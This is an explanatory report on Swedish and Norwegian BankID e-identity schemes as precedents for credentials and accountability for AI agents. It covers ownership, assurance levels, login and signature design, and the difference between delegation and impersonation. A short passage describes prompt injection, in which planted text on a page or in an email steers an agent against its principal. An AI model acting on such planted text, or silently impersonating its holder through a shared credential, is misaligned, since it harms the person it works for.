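# Bank-run national e-identity schemes as precedents for AI agent credentials and accountability

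## What bank-run electronic identity is, and the problem AI agents pose for it

A bank-run electronic identity (e-ID) is a digital credential that banks issue to their customers, who also use it for services outside the bank, such as logging in to the tax agency, signing a loan agreement or approving a payment. The best-known schemes are in Sweden and Norway. Both are called BankID, but they are separate systems with separate operators. Banks built them to identify human beings, but AI agents (software built on AI models that takes actions for a person, such as buying or filing something) now encounter the same logins.

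In *Ukens notater #91*, an October post on his Norwegian blog, Staugaard (2026) describes handing all his online shopping to an agent called Instinct. It looked up prices on comparison sites, checked his loyalty programmes for discounts and bought wherever the total was lowest. On its first task, it stopped at the BankID step because Staugaard would not give it his BankID. As a workaround for purchases, Instinct now pays through Vipps, a Norwegian mobile payment app. It enters his phone number at the checkout, and he approves the request on his phone.

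That trick does not work for much else. A Vipps approval covers one purchase, whereas the same BankID login gives access to his bank, his tax return and his health data, and he could sign a loan with it. So the agent gets "all of me or nothing", as he put it. He wanted something in between: an agent that may compare his insurance policies but not cancel one, or read his children's weekly school plan but not message the teacher. It could spend up to a sum he sets and would ask for his thumbprint above that. A log would record every step, and he could withdraw the permission with one tap. He calls the ban on sharing a BankID very sensible. The terms for holders from Stø (2026), the company behind Norway's BankID, let the issuer block a BankID that a robot appears to be using.

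### One login and the parties to it

Every login involves a holder, who is the person with the e-ID, and a relying party, which is the service that accepts it, such as a shop, a lender or a public agency. The issuer checks the holder's identity, issues the e-ID and answers for it. The scheme operator runs the shared system and its rulebook. In Sweden the issuers are banks, each serving its own customers. The operator is Finansiell ID-Teknik BID AB, which the banks own, according to BankID's Swedish issuer declaration. A private company becomes a relying party by signing a contract with one of the banks that sell the service, and the bank or the operator can refuse the company. Norway has moved to a single issuer, from 1 April 2026 according to Biometric Update's *NFC-based IDV with liveness delivers zero fraud, fewer support calls*. Staugaard identifies that issuer as Stø, so in Norway one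 company is both issuer and operator.

A Swede can use BankID to log in to her insurer's website and look at her home insurance. Her bank has already checked her identity, normally at a branch, and BankID treats that check as the foundation for everything later. She has installed the app and chosen a security code. When she picks BankID on the insurer's website, the site shows a QR code that changes every second, and she scans it with the app. The app displays the insurer's name. She checks that it matches the site she is on, then enters her code or uses her face or fingerprint. The insurer receives her name, her Swedish personal identity number and the name of the bank that issued her BankID. The rest happens in the insurer's own system, which matches the number to a customer and opens her policies. Neither the bank nor the operator learns why she logged in.

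If she had given her phone and code to a friend or a program, the insurer would have received the same name, number and bank.

### Authentication, authorisation and signature

That login gave the insurer authentication, which is proof of who someone is. Whether she may cancel the policy or see her husband's is a question of authorisation, which means establishing what someone is allowed to do. The insurer decides that from its own records after the e-ID has authenticated her. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, is the law under which EU countries recognise one another's e-IDs. It defines about sixty terms, including authentication and relying party, but not authorisation.

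To sign, the holder reads a text in the app and agrees to it by entering the same code used to log in. Because signing feels so much like logging in, the Swedish Agency for Digital Government's *Introduction to the Sweden Connect Technical Framework* (2026) describes it as "of the utmost importance" that users understand when they are signing. Swedish BankID signatures count as "advanced" under eIDAS, so a court may not reject one merely because it is electronic. Norwegian ones count as "qualified", which BankID in Norway says makes them legally equivalent to handwritten signatures throughout the EU and the European Economic Area. Stø also sells a lighter product, described in its *Discover Norway's most widely used ID solutions*, that lets a customer accept a short text in the app.

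The eIDAS definition of a signatory is awkward for AI agents because a signatory must be a natural person, meaning a human. A company can attach an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it, but the seal belongs to the company and software cannot own one. The regulation's definition of electronic identification also covers a person who represents another person or a company, but that representative must be human too. An agent that "signs" with a holder's BankID is therefore producing the holder's signature, or something that looks like it.

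### How sure is sure: the assurance levels

Assurance levels grade how strong the proof behind an e-ID is. eIDAS has three. Controls at level low are meant to decrease the risk that someone misuses or alters an identity, those at substantial to decrease that risk substantially, and those at high to prevent misuse and alteration. Sweden has four levels, and Digg's *The Trust Framework for Swedish E-Identification* (2022) sets the requirements for levels 2 to 4. At level 2, an issuer may identify an applicant remotely from images of an identity document and a face. At level 3, a remote applicant needs a document with electronically stored biometric data, which the issuer reads and compares with the person, unless the issuer already knows the applicant from a relationship that involves economically or legally significant transactions. Level 4 requires a visit in person or an existing e-ID of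 the same level, and the credential must be stored in a personal security module, such as the chip on a card.

Sweden's BankID is at assurance level 3, which BankID's *Secure and accessible digital identification* equates with "substantial" under eIDAS. Norway's BankID reaches "high" when the holder types a password and "substantial" with biometrics, and the scheme recommends the password for large payments and sensitive data. The Swedish state launched its own e-ID, SverigeID, on 1 December 2026. *Sweden Adds a State Digital ID* (Teige, 2026) reports that the police describe it as the country's only e-ID at level 4.

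These grades measure how firmly an issuer has tied a credential to a person and how hard it would be for a stranger to steal, but not who uses it after the holder has willingly shared it. Norway's BankID assures companies that "real people are logging in". An agent with the password would pass at level high, and that assurance would be wrong even though no security control had failed.

### Why banks, and how far the schemes reach

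Banks became issuers because they had already done the expensive part, identifying their customers as financial rules require, and were used to running infrastructure together. Citi's *The Age of Consent* traces the Swedish case back to 2001, when Sweden held the presidency of the EU Council and there was a push to make digital signatures legally binding. The banks had the public's trust and 2.7 million internet banking customers, and they had decided they were better off cooperating on login security than competing over it. They formed Finansiell ID-Teknik in 2002 and issued the first BankID in 2003. The tax and benefits agencies soon adapted their services to it, and a mobile version followed in 2010. Citi is a bank arguing for bank-run identity, so its account is favourable, but the dates are not in dispute, and the level 3 rule on existing customers shows that banks still have the same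 advantage.

The *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, warned that many people now rely heavily on a single commercial operator, while new arrivals, people with intellectual disabilities and people without a Swedish bank account struggle to get a BankID. Parliament approved a state e-ID, SverigeID, in June 2026 (Riksdagen, *En statlig e-legitimation*, 2026). It will not reduce the banks' dominance soon. On launch day private companies, including banks, could not connect to it, and Realtid's *Fiasko hotar statens utmanare till Bank-id* (2026) reported that three large public agencies had asked for exemptions from the state's connection system. Because of this concentration, a clause in one scheme's contract can determine whether AI agents are able to log in almost anywhere.

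Banks have built similar schemes in other countries, including Finland, Belgium, the Netherlands and Canada. The table compares four schemes that differ considerably in how often people use them. Sweden's user count comes from Habbe's *I morgon kommer nytt alternativ till Bank-id* (2026), and the figure of 7.9 billion uses in 2025 comes from Realtid. Norway's start date is based on the company's own count of twenty years in Stø's *BankID saves society billions*. The Danish figures come from *Numbers and Statistics* by Digst, Denmark's digital government agency, and the Czech figures from Bank iD's *Souhrn za rok 2025*.

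| Scheme | Operator and type of owner | Start | Users | Uses per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: BankID | Finansiell ID-Teknik; banks | 2003 | 8.8 million (November 2026, Habbe) | about 900 |
| Norway: BankID | Stø; banks | mid-2000s | 4.7 million (BankID) | more than 200 |
| Denmark: MitID | state and banks jointly | 2021 | 5.5 million (April 2025, Digst) | about 195 |
| Czechia: Bank iD | Bank iD; banks | 2021 | 5.1 million (2025, Bank iD) | about 10 |

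The Swedish and Danish rates are total uses divided by the number of users, so they are rough. MitID quickly replaced an older Danish e-ID, NemID, which is now closed. Digst's *NemID statistik ekstern rapport april 2023* (2023) shows NemID transactions with public and private services falling from 34.7 million in May 2022 to 3.2 million in April 2023.

The last column matters most here. Swedes use BankID two or three times a day, so an agent that cannot pass a BankID check cannot do many everyday tasks for them. Czech users log in less than once a month, so the same obstacle would be a minor nuisance.

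### Delegation and impersonation

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login. It defines an agent as an AI system that can act on decisions it makes while running, in pursuit of some goal. Such a system can act for its principal in two very different ways.

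In impersonation, the agent uses the principal's own credential, and the service cannot tell the two apart. In delegation, the principal gives the agent limited authority and the agent keeps its own identity, so the service has to check which agent this is and what the principal has allowed it to do. South observed that agents today often act indistinguishably from their users, so nobody can say afterwards who did what, and argued that delegation should replace impersonation. Staugaard drew the same distinction from the customer's side, writing that his agent needs permission to do something for him but does not need to be him.

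As a compromise, the agent can open the site and the holder can approve the login on his phone. This is still impersonation, even though the holder keeps his password, because the service treats the session as the holder's and the agent can do everything there that he could. It differs from the Vipps case because the approval confirms the holder's identity instead of authorizing one payment of one amount.

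A click is a fairly clear record of what a person wanted, but an agent acting for that person may be working from a spoken request and a forwarded email thread. South points out that the agent has to work out the limits of its own authority from such material. A mandate, a recorded statement of what a representative may do, within what limits and until when, would set those limits beforehand. Asking the principal to confirm each step works only when there are few steps, and South expects people to face thousands of such requests and start approving them by reflex. Staugaard's spending limit, which requires his thumbprint only for purchases above it, is a sensible answer for shopping, but it is harder to see an equivalent for a tax return or a health record.

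### Four questions for any scheme that admits agents

The most basic questions are who may act for the holder and how the relying party can learn the limits of that permission when a BankID login provides only the holder's name, identifying number and bank.

People also need a way to end an agent's permission. The holder of a Swedish BankID can block it at any time, but the block is permanent, and the holder then needs a new BankID. That is reasonable when a phone is stolen, but drastic as a way to dismiss an agent, because it locks the holder out too.

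Fraudsters pose as the bank or the police and talk people into logging in with BankID, so Swedish holders are advised never to use it at someone else's request. An agent is vulnerable to a similar trick called prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, to steer it against its principal's wishes.

In Sweden, who pays when something goes wrong depends on what the holder used their BankID for. BankID explains that the Payment Services Act, with its rules on unauthorised transactions, applies when a BankID starts a payment. When the same BankID signs a credit agreement, the act does not apply, and the holder's duties come from the contract with the bank. If an agent paid a bill and then signed for a loan, the act would cover the payment and the contract would cover the loan.

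## Who owns, issues and pays for the schemes

In Sweden and Norway, competing banks jointly own the company that runs their country's BankID login. The banks agree among themselves on the rules that determine whether a robot may use a BankID and who is responsible for a loan it signs. Rival firms that wanted to vouch for AI agents together would also have to decide who owns the shared company, who can join, who can be expelled and what each use costs.

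### Sweden: banks as owners, customers and resellers

In 2022, seven banks owned Finansiell ID-Teknik, which operates Swedish BankID. Its *Sustainability report 2022* lists the shares as 28.3% each for Handelsbanken and Swedbank, 18.3% for SEB, 10% each for Länsförsäkringar Bank and Skandiabanken, 3.3% for Danske Bank and 1.8% for Ikano Bank. No single bank had a majority, but Handelsbanken and Swedbank had one together if votes followed shares.

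The banks also buy the service from the company and resell logins to shops, insurers and public bodies. Several banks sell BankID logins, so an insurer that wants them on its website can presumably shop around. Finansiell ID-Teknik's *Trademark Guide* mentions one other way to get them, through Digg, the government's digital agency. A bank can issue BankIDs without owning part of the operator. The government counted ten issuing banks in the bill that the Riksdagen passed in June 2026.

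Finansiell ID-Teknik's *Privacy policy, BankID service* (2023) makes the issuing bank responsible for the holder's personal data. The operator handles the data on the bank's instructions, including when it prepares the figures that banks use for invoices. Almost the only thing the operator does on its own responsibility is check the population register and block the BankIDs of people who have died or otherwise left the register.

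The banks also keep a joint register of people who may not get a new BankID. Each entry holds only a personal identity number and the date the entry lapses. The banks agreed on the grounds for an entry, such as suspected fraud or an attempt to use another person's BankID. Once one bank enters a number, the others also refuse that person a new BankID. The banks need special permission from the Swedish privacy authority to keep the register.

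A scheme for agents would benefit from something similar, because otherwise a developer whose agents one member had caught cheating could sign up with another member. The drawback of the Swedish version is that a wrong entry shuts a person out of every bank's BankID at once, and the policy's advice to anyone with questions about a refusal is to contact the bank.

### Norway: from six issuers to one

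Norwegian ownership has an extra layer, since Vipps Holding owns all of Stø and 104 banks own Vipps Holding, according to Stø's *Regulatoriske avklaringer for datadeling i BankID Antisvindel 2.0* (2026). The two largest stakes are 46.9% and 23.7%, so ownership is more concentrated than the number of banks suggests. The rulebook comes from a separate company, Bits, which handles shared infrastructure for the Norwegian banks. An issuer joins the scheme by agreeing to that rulebook.

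Until 2026 BankID had six issuers, so most of its 104 owner banks cannot have been formal issuers themselves. In February 2023 a working group at Finans Norge, the finance industry's trade association, recommended that Stø become the only issuer, and the association's banking board agreed the same month. Bits' *Tillegg til Regler om BankID for overføring av utstederrollen til Stø AS* (2023) followed in October, but the new rules could not take effect until Stø was ready. Bits' *Ikrafttredelse av tilleggsregler til Regler om BankID* (2025) set the date at 1 January 2026, about three years after the recommendation. Holders and merchants moved over during the following months.

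Stø said the change came about because the banks wanted a simpler way of governing and issuing BankID, technology was moving quickly, and the revised eIDAS rules and Norway's national e-ID strategy were raising expectations. Stø also argued that more people could get a BankID if issuing it did not depend on a bank.

That last reason is still mostly a promise. Stø's *Agreement on Personal BankID* (2026) makes Stø the issuer to both people and companies. But in *Avtale om BankID*, the savings bank Fana Sparebank's copy of the holder terms, Stø appoints the banks as its helpers for issuing, administration and customer support, under the heading "Banken gir deg BankID" (the bank gives you BankID). Holders still deal with the bank, although their contract is with Stø.

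Stø now has the same contract with every holder in the country, which matters for AI agents. If it wanted to let holders authorise an agent, or ban them from doing so, it would have to change one set of terms rather than persuade six issuers.

Stø is not a bank, and it concluded that the Norwegian act on financial undertakings does not cover it, which complicates the sharing of fraud data. It is instead covered by the act on electronic trust services, which the communications authority, Nkom, enforces. *Oppfølging av avvik for BankID på sikkerhetsnivå «høyt»*, from the state's digitalisation directorate, Digdir, describes a case in which Nkom found a fault in how BankID's code devices were reaching customers. Nkom gave BankID four weeks to document that it still met the requirements for level "high". Digdir told public bodies that nothing had changed for now, but that a lower grade would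 affect every service that requires "high".

About 12,000 public services accept BankID, so lowering its grade, Nkom's most obvious sanction, would harm the people Nkom is protecting as well as the company. I expect the same problem with any agent credential this widely used. A regulator can credibly threaten to downgrade a scheme only while relying parties have an alternative.

### What a login costs

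Holders seldom pay for BankID, although some Swedish banks charge for the card version. The relying parties pay, and in Norway they pay per transaction, according to *Important information*, a notice that the e-ID login reseller Signicat sent its customers before a price increase. Stø has separate prices for a login at level "high", a login with biometrics, a signature and a customer-checking service. It raised all four by 3.3% on 1 January 2026, in line with consumer prices, and Signicat passed the increase on.

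Prices influence what services ask for. Signicat suggested that the biometric login could be a cheaper version "sufficient for most purposes", which gives a shop a reason to accept the lower assurance level. That login is also harder for an agent to complete alone, because software can enter a password but cannot supply a fingerprint. Signicat also told customers that it would phase out signatures built on an ordinary login, citing BankID's guidelines rather than money. A service that relied on a login for signing now has to buy a signature from BankID or another provider. Signicat said that Stø had decided these changes and that Signicat had no direct control over them.

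Per-login pricing gives a service a reason to shut out agents, even ones it trusts completely. An agent that logged in to an electricity supplier every hour to look for a better tariff would do so 8,760 times a year, roughly forty times as often as the average Norwegian holder uses BankID for everything, and the supplier would pay for each login without gaining a customer. The sensible fix is one approval that covers many visits, but this would replace thousands of paid logins with one, so the operator has little financial reason to offer it. This is an inference from how the pricing works, and a scheme could avoid the problem by charging for the approval itself.

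### Dependence and exclusion

Stø published an estimate by the consultancy Oslo Economics that BankID brings Norwegian society a net gain of 1.77 billion kroner a year. In *Helhetlig, trygg og inkluderende digital identitetsforvaltning i Norge*, Kjørven, Riisnæs and colleagues (2025) examined who benefits from Norway's digital identity system and who bears the costs. They called the system both a success and a catastrophe, because some public bodies save money by going digital while the police and prosecutors get a growing number of fraud cases. Their project, led from the University of Oslo, had run a free legal clinic for people with e-ID problems, so they saw more of the failures than the successes.

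For example, Bendik, a man with Down's syndrome, cannot use Norway's digital public services because he cannot get a BankID. When an association for people with intellectual disabilities complained to the country's discrimination tribunal, the ministry for digitalisation answered that it had no authority over how the banks interpret and apply the rules for issuing BankID.

To get a BankID in Sweden, a person needs a Swedish personal identity number and an account with an issuing bank, and each bank sets its own age limit. Finansiell ID-Teknik reported that 99.2% of Swedes between 18 and 67 had a BankID in 2022, but that age range excludes the people most likely to lack one. Surveys that the government cited in the Riksdagen bill found that 84% of people aged 65 or over use the mobile version. Among those aged 76 or over, the share is a little over 70%, up from 50% in 2021.

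An agent credential based on BankID would have the same gaps. People who struggle with websites may have the most use for an agent, but they would be among the least likely to get one that services accept.

The other drawback is dependence on BankID. In the bill, the government noted that the National Audit Office had raised the lack of competition as early as 2009. BankID was available 99.97% of the time in 2022, which means under three hours of downtime. The worry is a longer failure, such as one caused by a sustained attack, with nothing to switch to. The Riksbank's *Government e-identification as an alternative to BankID for payments is positive* (2026) argues that a state e-ID would provide that fallback and increase competition, as long as it works for payments and on a phone.

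### SverigeID on its first day

On its launch day, people could use SverigeID only to log in to the online portal of the police, who issue it. There they can book a passport appointment, follow some police reports and request extracts from registers, according to Habbe's *1 december får svenskarna ny legitimation* (2026). They could not use SverigeID to file a tax return or apply for parental benefit. They could not use it to sign anything either, according to FinWave Japan's *スウェーデン、国発行の電子ID「SverigeID」を提供開始 当初は警察サイトのログインに対応* (2026).

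To get SverigeID, a person visits a police office and applies for a new identity card, which costs 500 kronor. Services pay for BankID, so SverigeID moves the visible cost to the holder. For each login on a phone, the holder must scan the card with the phone and enter a PIN. This is less convenient than BankID, but an AI agent cannot physically scan the card, so it is much harder for a holder to hand over SverigeID by sharing a password.

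The law could widen the use of SverigeID, because public bodies that ask people for an e-ID must accept every e-ID in the state's authorisation system that meets the assurance level they require. The duty does not extend to banks. Freja eID's *Sweden's New e-ID Law* explains the duty to public bodies, but the company sells a competing e-ID that benefits from the same rule.

Even public bodies have been slow to connect. According to Realtid, the tax agency estimated that connecting through the state's chosen model would take two years, compared with a couple of weeks using its own infrastructure. The social insurance agency expects connecting to cost it an extra 30 to 50 million kronor, according to Habbe. By launch day 183 public bodies had signed agreements, but Digg had no overall picture of how many were ready. Teige reported that Digg has raised the exclusion of private companies with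 its ministry.

Digg's *En säker och tillgänglig statlig e-legitimation* proposed offering the state e-ID to people who have a coordination number and can prove their identity. Sweden gives these numbers to people who have ties to the country but are not registered residents. The government left out those who are not Swedish citizens, citing practical difficulties, and said it would return to the question.

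Since 2009 the Swedish tax agency has issued identity cards that carry an e-ID. The e-ID meets the highest Swedish assurance level, but it needs a computer and a card reader, and in practice people use it only with the tax agency. The banks never accepted it, according to their trade association. Despite its security, the e-ID was of little use because almost no organisation accepted it, and an agent credential with the same technical merits and the same lack of relying parties would be of little use too.

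### Denmark, Finland and Canada

Denmark has divided the work differently. A subsidiary of the payments company Nets supplied NemID, the e-ID introduced in 2010. Danish and Norwegian banks owned Nets until 2014, when they sold it to two private equity firms and a Danish pension fund. After the sale, the state and the banks both relied on an outside company's product for the national login. For NemID's successor, MitID, the state's digital agency and the banks' association formed a partnership, which controls the system and hired Nets to build and run it.

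Finnish banks shared a technical standard, Tupas, but each ran its own login, and they never set up a joint company as the Swedish banks did. A web shop therefore needed a contract with every bank whose customers it wanted to reach. Finnish law replaced this with a trust network. Identification providers that join must pass logins on to one another, so a service needs a contract with only one of them. The law caps what providers may charge each other for this, and the communications regulator supervises the network.

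In Canada, the technology company SecureKey launched Verified.Me in 2019 with several of the largest banks, whose customers could use it to prove their identity to other services. In 2021 Interac, the country's debit network, bought the Canadian rights to SecureKey's digital identity business.

One explanation for why rival banks cooperate is that none of them can take over the customer relationship. Sweden fits this well, because each bank keeps its own customers and the operator has no contract with holders or with most services. Norway fits less well, because Stø now has a contract with every holder. The banks accepted that because they own Stø and still handle the customer contact. The important question seems to be whether the operator can use its position to take business away from the member banks.

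Even in that weaker form, the claim's condition is not necessary. In Finland, a law brought providers into one network on terms they had not reached on their own. A lack of rivalry does not guarantee cooperation either. Swedish public agencies do not compete for taxpayers, yet three of the largest asked to stay out of the shared system because of its cost and flaws.

### Who could run a scheme for agents

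Banks would find it easiest to start issuing agent credentials. They have checked who their customers are, they have contracts with thousands of services, and in Sweden they already run a register that makes an expulsion apply everywhere. But a good shopping agent will eventually tell its principal to move a mortgage or savings account to a competitor, and a bank that decides which agents may log in would also decide which agents can give that advice. Banks also have a poor record of providing access to people they do not want as customers.

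Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes for payments by AI agents in 2025. Card networks have experience applying common rules, including dispute procedures, across many thousands of competing banks and merchants, and Interac's purchase in Canada suggests that identity services can fit well within a payment network. But the card networks' rules cover payments, and an agent that reads a school's weekly plan or drafts a tax return makes no payment. Depending on two American companies would also not reassure a country that worries about relying on one domestic operator.

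AI companies have information that nobody else does, such as which model is running, on whose account and what it has done, and they can stop it at once. But they would be vouching for a product they sell. They are also the candidates most likely to want the customer for themselves, so competing developers, banks and shops have reason to be wary of a scheme run by a single AI company. Several developers could jointly own an operator, with no shareholder above 30%, as in Sweden. That would protect them from each other, but it would give no say to the people and services that depend on the scheme.

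A state can require services to accept a credential, it can include people no bank wants as customers, and it earns nothing per login. But although the Swedish state passed a law and issued SverigeID at the highest assurance level, only one portal accepted it on the first day. A state that issued agent credentials would also hold a record of which agents its citizens use and for what, which many people would dislike more than a bank having it.

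Finland's arrangement looks the most promising of those described here because it does not require choosing a single issuer. Banks, card networks and AI companies could all vouch for agents if they accepted one another's credentials, kept to a price cap and answered to a regulator that could remove one of them without shutting down the rest. The hard part would be agreeing on the rules in time. Norwegian banks took three years to change who issues a credential that already worked, and nobody has yet settled what an agent's credential should contain.

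## How a login or signature is made and what record it leaves

A BankID uses two keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them, so anyone can verify a signature without being able to forge one. The issuer adds a certificate, a file in which it vouches that the public key belongs to a named person. In Sweden, the private key is stored in the app on the holder's phone, and the holder logs in by using that key to sign a small package of data.

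### Enrolment

A certificate is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. The simplest check is a branch visit, but Digg also lets an issuer rely on an e-ID the applicant already has, if its assurance level is at least as high as the new one's. Swedish banks may also rely on their own earlier checks, so a customer whom the bank has already identified and given a code device can use that device in the internet bank to get a BankID, according to BankID. Nobody checks the customer's face again, so whether the new BankID goes to the right person depends on who has the code device at the time.

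In Norway, a remote check replaces the visit. BankID's *Identity check with passport* describes how an adult uses a phone to scan a passport or national identity card, and then their own face. People may also have to do this when they start using the Norwegian app. In *ID Verification*, BankID promises to delete the scans after 30 days.

Digg's rules also require issuers to prevent any single employee from obtaining an e-ID in someone else's name, and to check each application against an official register. If an issuer delivers a level 3 e-ID online, it must alert the named person separately, or take an equally effective measure, so that they find out if a fraudster has enrolled in their name.

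The Swedish holder then chooses a security code of at least six characters, and the app rejects codes that are too simple. After more than five wrong attempts in a row, BankID blocks the credential. If the code has six digits, a thief who has the phone gets about six guesses at a million possible codes, and is much more likely to succeed by tricking the holder into revealing it. A BankID lasts at most five years. One person can have several BankIDs from different banks, and most internet banks list them all, so a holder can spot one she never ordered.

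### From the website to the phone

BankID's *Developers*, the documentation for Swedish relying parties, sets out the steps of a login. When a holder logs in to her insurer on a laptop and uses BankID on her phone, they are as follows:

1. The insurer's server asks BankID to open an order. It identifies itself with a certificate from the bank that sold it the service. The certificate contains the name, of at most 40 characters, that the app will show the holder.
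2. BankID returns an order reference, a start token and a start secret.
3. The server uses the token and the secret to compute a new QR code every second, and the website displays it. The order lapses if nobody scans a code within 30 seconds, although the server can keep opening new orders for several minutes.
4. The holder scans the code, reads the name and any text in the app, and unlocks her private key with her code, face or fingerprint.
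5. The app signs the data and BankID checks the signature.
6. The server, which has been asking every two seconds whether the order is complete, receives the holder's details and the signature.

Most of this design is meant to ensure that the person at the website is also the person holding the phone. A fake website cannot choose the name the app displays, because that name comes from the certificate. The start secret stays on the server, so nobody who sees one QR code can compute the next. A fraudster can still open a genuine order at a real bank and show its code to a victim, and the app will display the bank's real name. But each code soon expires, so the fraudster has to relay new ones live.

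Until version 6.0 of the interface, released in May 2023 according to BankID's *Web service API*, a service could start an order remotely with only a personal identity number, and the request would reach the holder's phone wherever the holder was. In April 2025, BankID also ended support for static QR codes.

If the website and the app are on the same phone, the holder does not need a QR code. The website opens the app through a link containing a token, and afterwards the insurer's server should check that the IP address BankID reports matches the one the server detects. BankID also asks the service to put a one-time value in the web address the app uses to send the holder back, so that the service can check that the returning device is the one that began the login. The programming documentation site pkg.go.dev has a copy of that instruction.

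According to software documentation on docs.rs, a service can require the security code even from holders who normally use a fingerprint. It can also have the holder tap a passport or national identity card against the phone. BankID checks with the police that the document is genuine, valid and the holder's own, according to its *Verification of ID document*. BankID's *Tap your passport and confirm your identity* gives large transfers as an example of when a bank might want this check, and the same tap lets people renew a BankID without visiting a branch.

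### What the key signs

Lidén Borell (2010), in *Signature format*, published a template of the Swedish signed answer as part of FriBID, a program meant to be compatible with BankID. Some details have probably changed since, but ZignSec, a company that sells identity checks, describes the same main parts. In simplified form, the app collects

D = (f, m, h, n, r)

Here f marks whether the holder is logging in or signing, m is the text on the screen, h is optional data that the holder does not see, n is a one-time value from the server, and r is the domain name and IP address of the relying party's server. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if a single character of the data changes. If C is the holder's certificate with those of the issuers above it, and k is the private key, the signature is

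s = Sign(k, H(D), H(C))

Each element closes off a particular kind of cheating.

| Element | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Text shown (m) | The service replaces the text after the holder has signed |
| One-time value (n) | A thief copies an old answer and sends it again |
| Relying party (r) | A dishonest service forwards the answer to another service |
| Function (f) | Someone presents a login as a signature |
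| Certificates (C) | Someone attaches a different certificate to the signature |
| Time, from a separate file | Someone uses a blocked or expired BankID and backdates the result |

The template has no field for the time, so the service gets it from the certificate status response, a dated confirmation that the certificate was valid. BankID's *Technical requirements* require the service to store this response with the signature. The service does not have to verify the signature, because BankID has already done so, and in everyday use it relies on BankID's answer. The signature matters mainly in a later dispute, when an expert can check it with ordinary software.

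The hidden data h is the weak point. According to BankID's specification, as quoted by ZignSec, including it "definitely violates" the principle that people see what they sign. A service could use it to attach the hash of a contract too long for a phone screen, but the holder would then have to trust that the website had displayed the same contract.

### Norway: a statement signed by the operator

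Stø's *Terms for Merchants’ Access to and Use of the BankID Service* require Norwegian relying parties to connect through OpenID Connect, a common standard for web logins. The website sends the holder's browser to BankID, which carries out the login and sends the browser back with a one-time code. The website's server exchanges that code for an ID token, a small file signed by BankID.

BankID's *ID Token* says the file can include the person's name and birthdate, the relying party, the one-time value, a session number, the time and the assurance level. Only services with a legal basis for storing the national identity number receive it, whereas every Swedish service does. In BankID's example, the file expires 300 seconds after BankID issues it. The file can also show whether the person used the app, a password or a hardware key, but BankID's *Understanding authentication methods (amr)* tells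 merchants never to use that information as a security mechanism.

Norway's BankID now treats the ID token as the proof of a login, but the token has no signature made with the holder's key. Merchants could previously request a "BankID Proof", which contained such a signature, a status response for the holder's certificate and a hash that could include the merchant's one-time value. BankID stopped supporting it on 28 October 2025, as it retired an old server. The evidence for a Norwegian login is therefore a statement by the operator, unlike in Sweden, where it is a signature by the holder's key.

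This could matter in court. A holder who denies a Swedish login has to explain how someone else used her key, while a holder who denies a Norwegian login can argue that Stø's system made a mistake. Stø would then supply the main evidence about its own system. Swedish holders also depend on the operator's software to show them the right text and protect the key, which narrows the difference. Other countries use both approaches. Signaturgruppen, a Danish company that connects services to e-IDs, signs the token itself, according to its *Transaction signing*. With Smart-ID, an app from the Baltic countries, the service receives the user's signature and certificate even for a login.

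Norway has a good way to tie a login to one act. The service attaches a permission statement P, which for a payment contains the amount and the payee's name. BankID puts a hash of the statement, H(P), in the token, so the service can later show which payment the holder approved. Other permission types cover adding a bank account or confirming a short text. Stø's *BankID Approval* describes how the app displays a text of up to 250 characters, which the holder accepts with biometrics and a tap.

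BankID's *Introduction* describes how a holder signs a document on the new Norwegian platform. She logs in at level "high" and accepts the certificate she is about to get. BankID then generates a key and a certificate on its own infrastructure, instead of using a long-lived key. The certificate expires after about 15 minutes, so nobody needs to check later whether someone blocked it. Anyone checking the signature years afterwards needs to know when the holder made it, so the platform can add a timestamp that is valid as legal evidence. According to BankID's *Signature Validation*, the signature must also match the document, the certificate must trace back to a company on the EU's list of trusted providers, and the relying party must make sure that the signer is the person it expected.

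What the holder sees when signing depends on how the merchant connects to BankID. In one version, BankID shows the PDF on its own signing page. In the other, BankID provides no display and signs only hashes that the merchant sends. In BankID's documented sequence for this second version, the merchant computes the final hash after the holder has finished her part, so she relies on the merchant's software to ensure that the key signs the document she read. The merchant must make sure she gets a copy, which helps her discover a swapped document but does not prevent the swap. Signicat told its customers that from 1 May 2026 the BankID app would no longer display text for signing, and that Signicat would instead show a short statement on its own signing page.

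The Norwegian design is weaker than the Swedish one, which shows the text being signed on the phone, separate from the website. If malware or an AI agent controls the browser, a Norwegian holder cannot use her phone to check the document independently.

### What the signature proves

Mathematically, a valid Swedish BankID signature shows only that somebody unlocked the holder's private key on the device that stores it and used the key on exactly this data. A Norwegian document signature shows only that Stø's system created a key after a successful login in the holder's name and used it on exactly this data. Both show less than BankID's Norwegian guide claims when it describes a digital signature as proof that "a specific person signed a specific document".

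Neither one shows who was holding the phone. A passport tap does not help much if a man knows his wife's code and her passport is at home, but a face check would. Norway's BankID, which handled close to 901 million transactions in 2025, has made checks for a live face central to its strategy, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

Even a perfect face check would not show a court whether the holder understood the text or could safely have refused. Signicat's example of a statement for people to sign begins "I have read and understood the attached documents". The signature proves that the holder's login was used to approve that sentence, but someone can approve it without reading anything. A court can also consider other evidence, such as the holder's age, the time of night or what happened to the money. Nobody looks into this for ordinary transactions, and the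 system works because most people who unlock their own phone do mean to log in.

### Who keeps the records

In Sweden, the signed response goes to the relying party, which alone keeps the signed text and decides how long to store it. According to BankID, the operator stores events for at most five years, and holders can search the past four years of events in the app and see IP addresses, location information and which BankID was used. The history covers all of a holder's BankIDs, not only the one on that phone. The issuing bank keeps the application and contract for at least ten years after the BankID expires.

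These periods are too short for long contracts. A lender may keep a signed loan agreement for twenty years, but the data on where the phone was at signing disappears after five. If a borrower discovers in year six that her ex-husband signed a loan in her name, the lender still has the signature, but the evidence that might clear her is gone. Some lenders might record an IP address themselves, but she could not count on it.

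Keeping the log longer would reduce privacy. At about 900 uses a year, the average Swede's four-year history has roughly 3,600 entries, many with a location. It probably shows which clinic, bank, dating site and trade union she uses, though it contains nothing about what she did there. The history is useful to her, but anyone with her phone and code can also read it.

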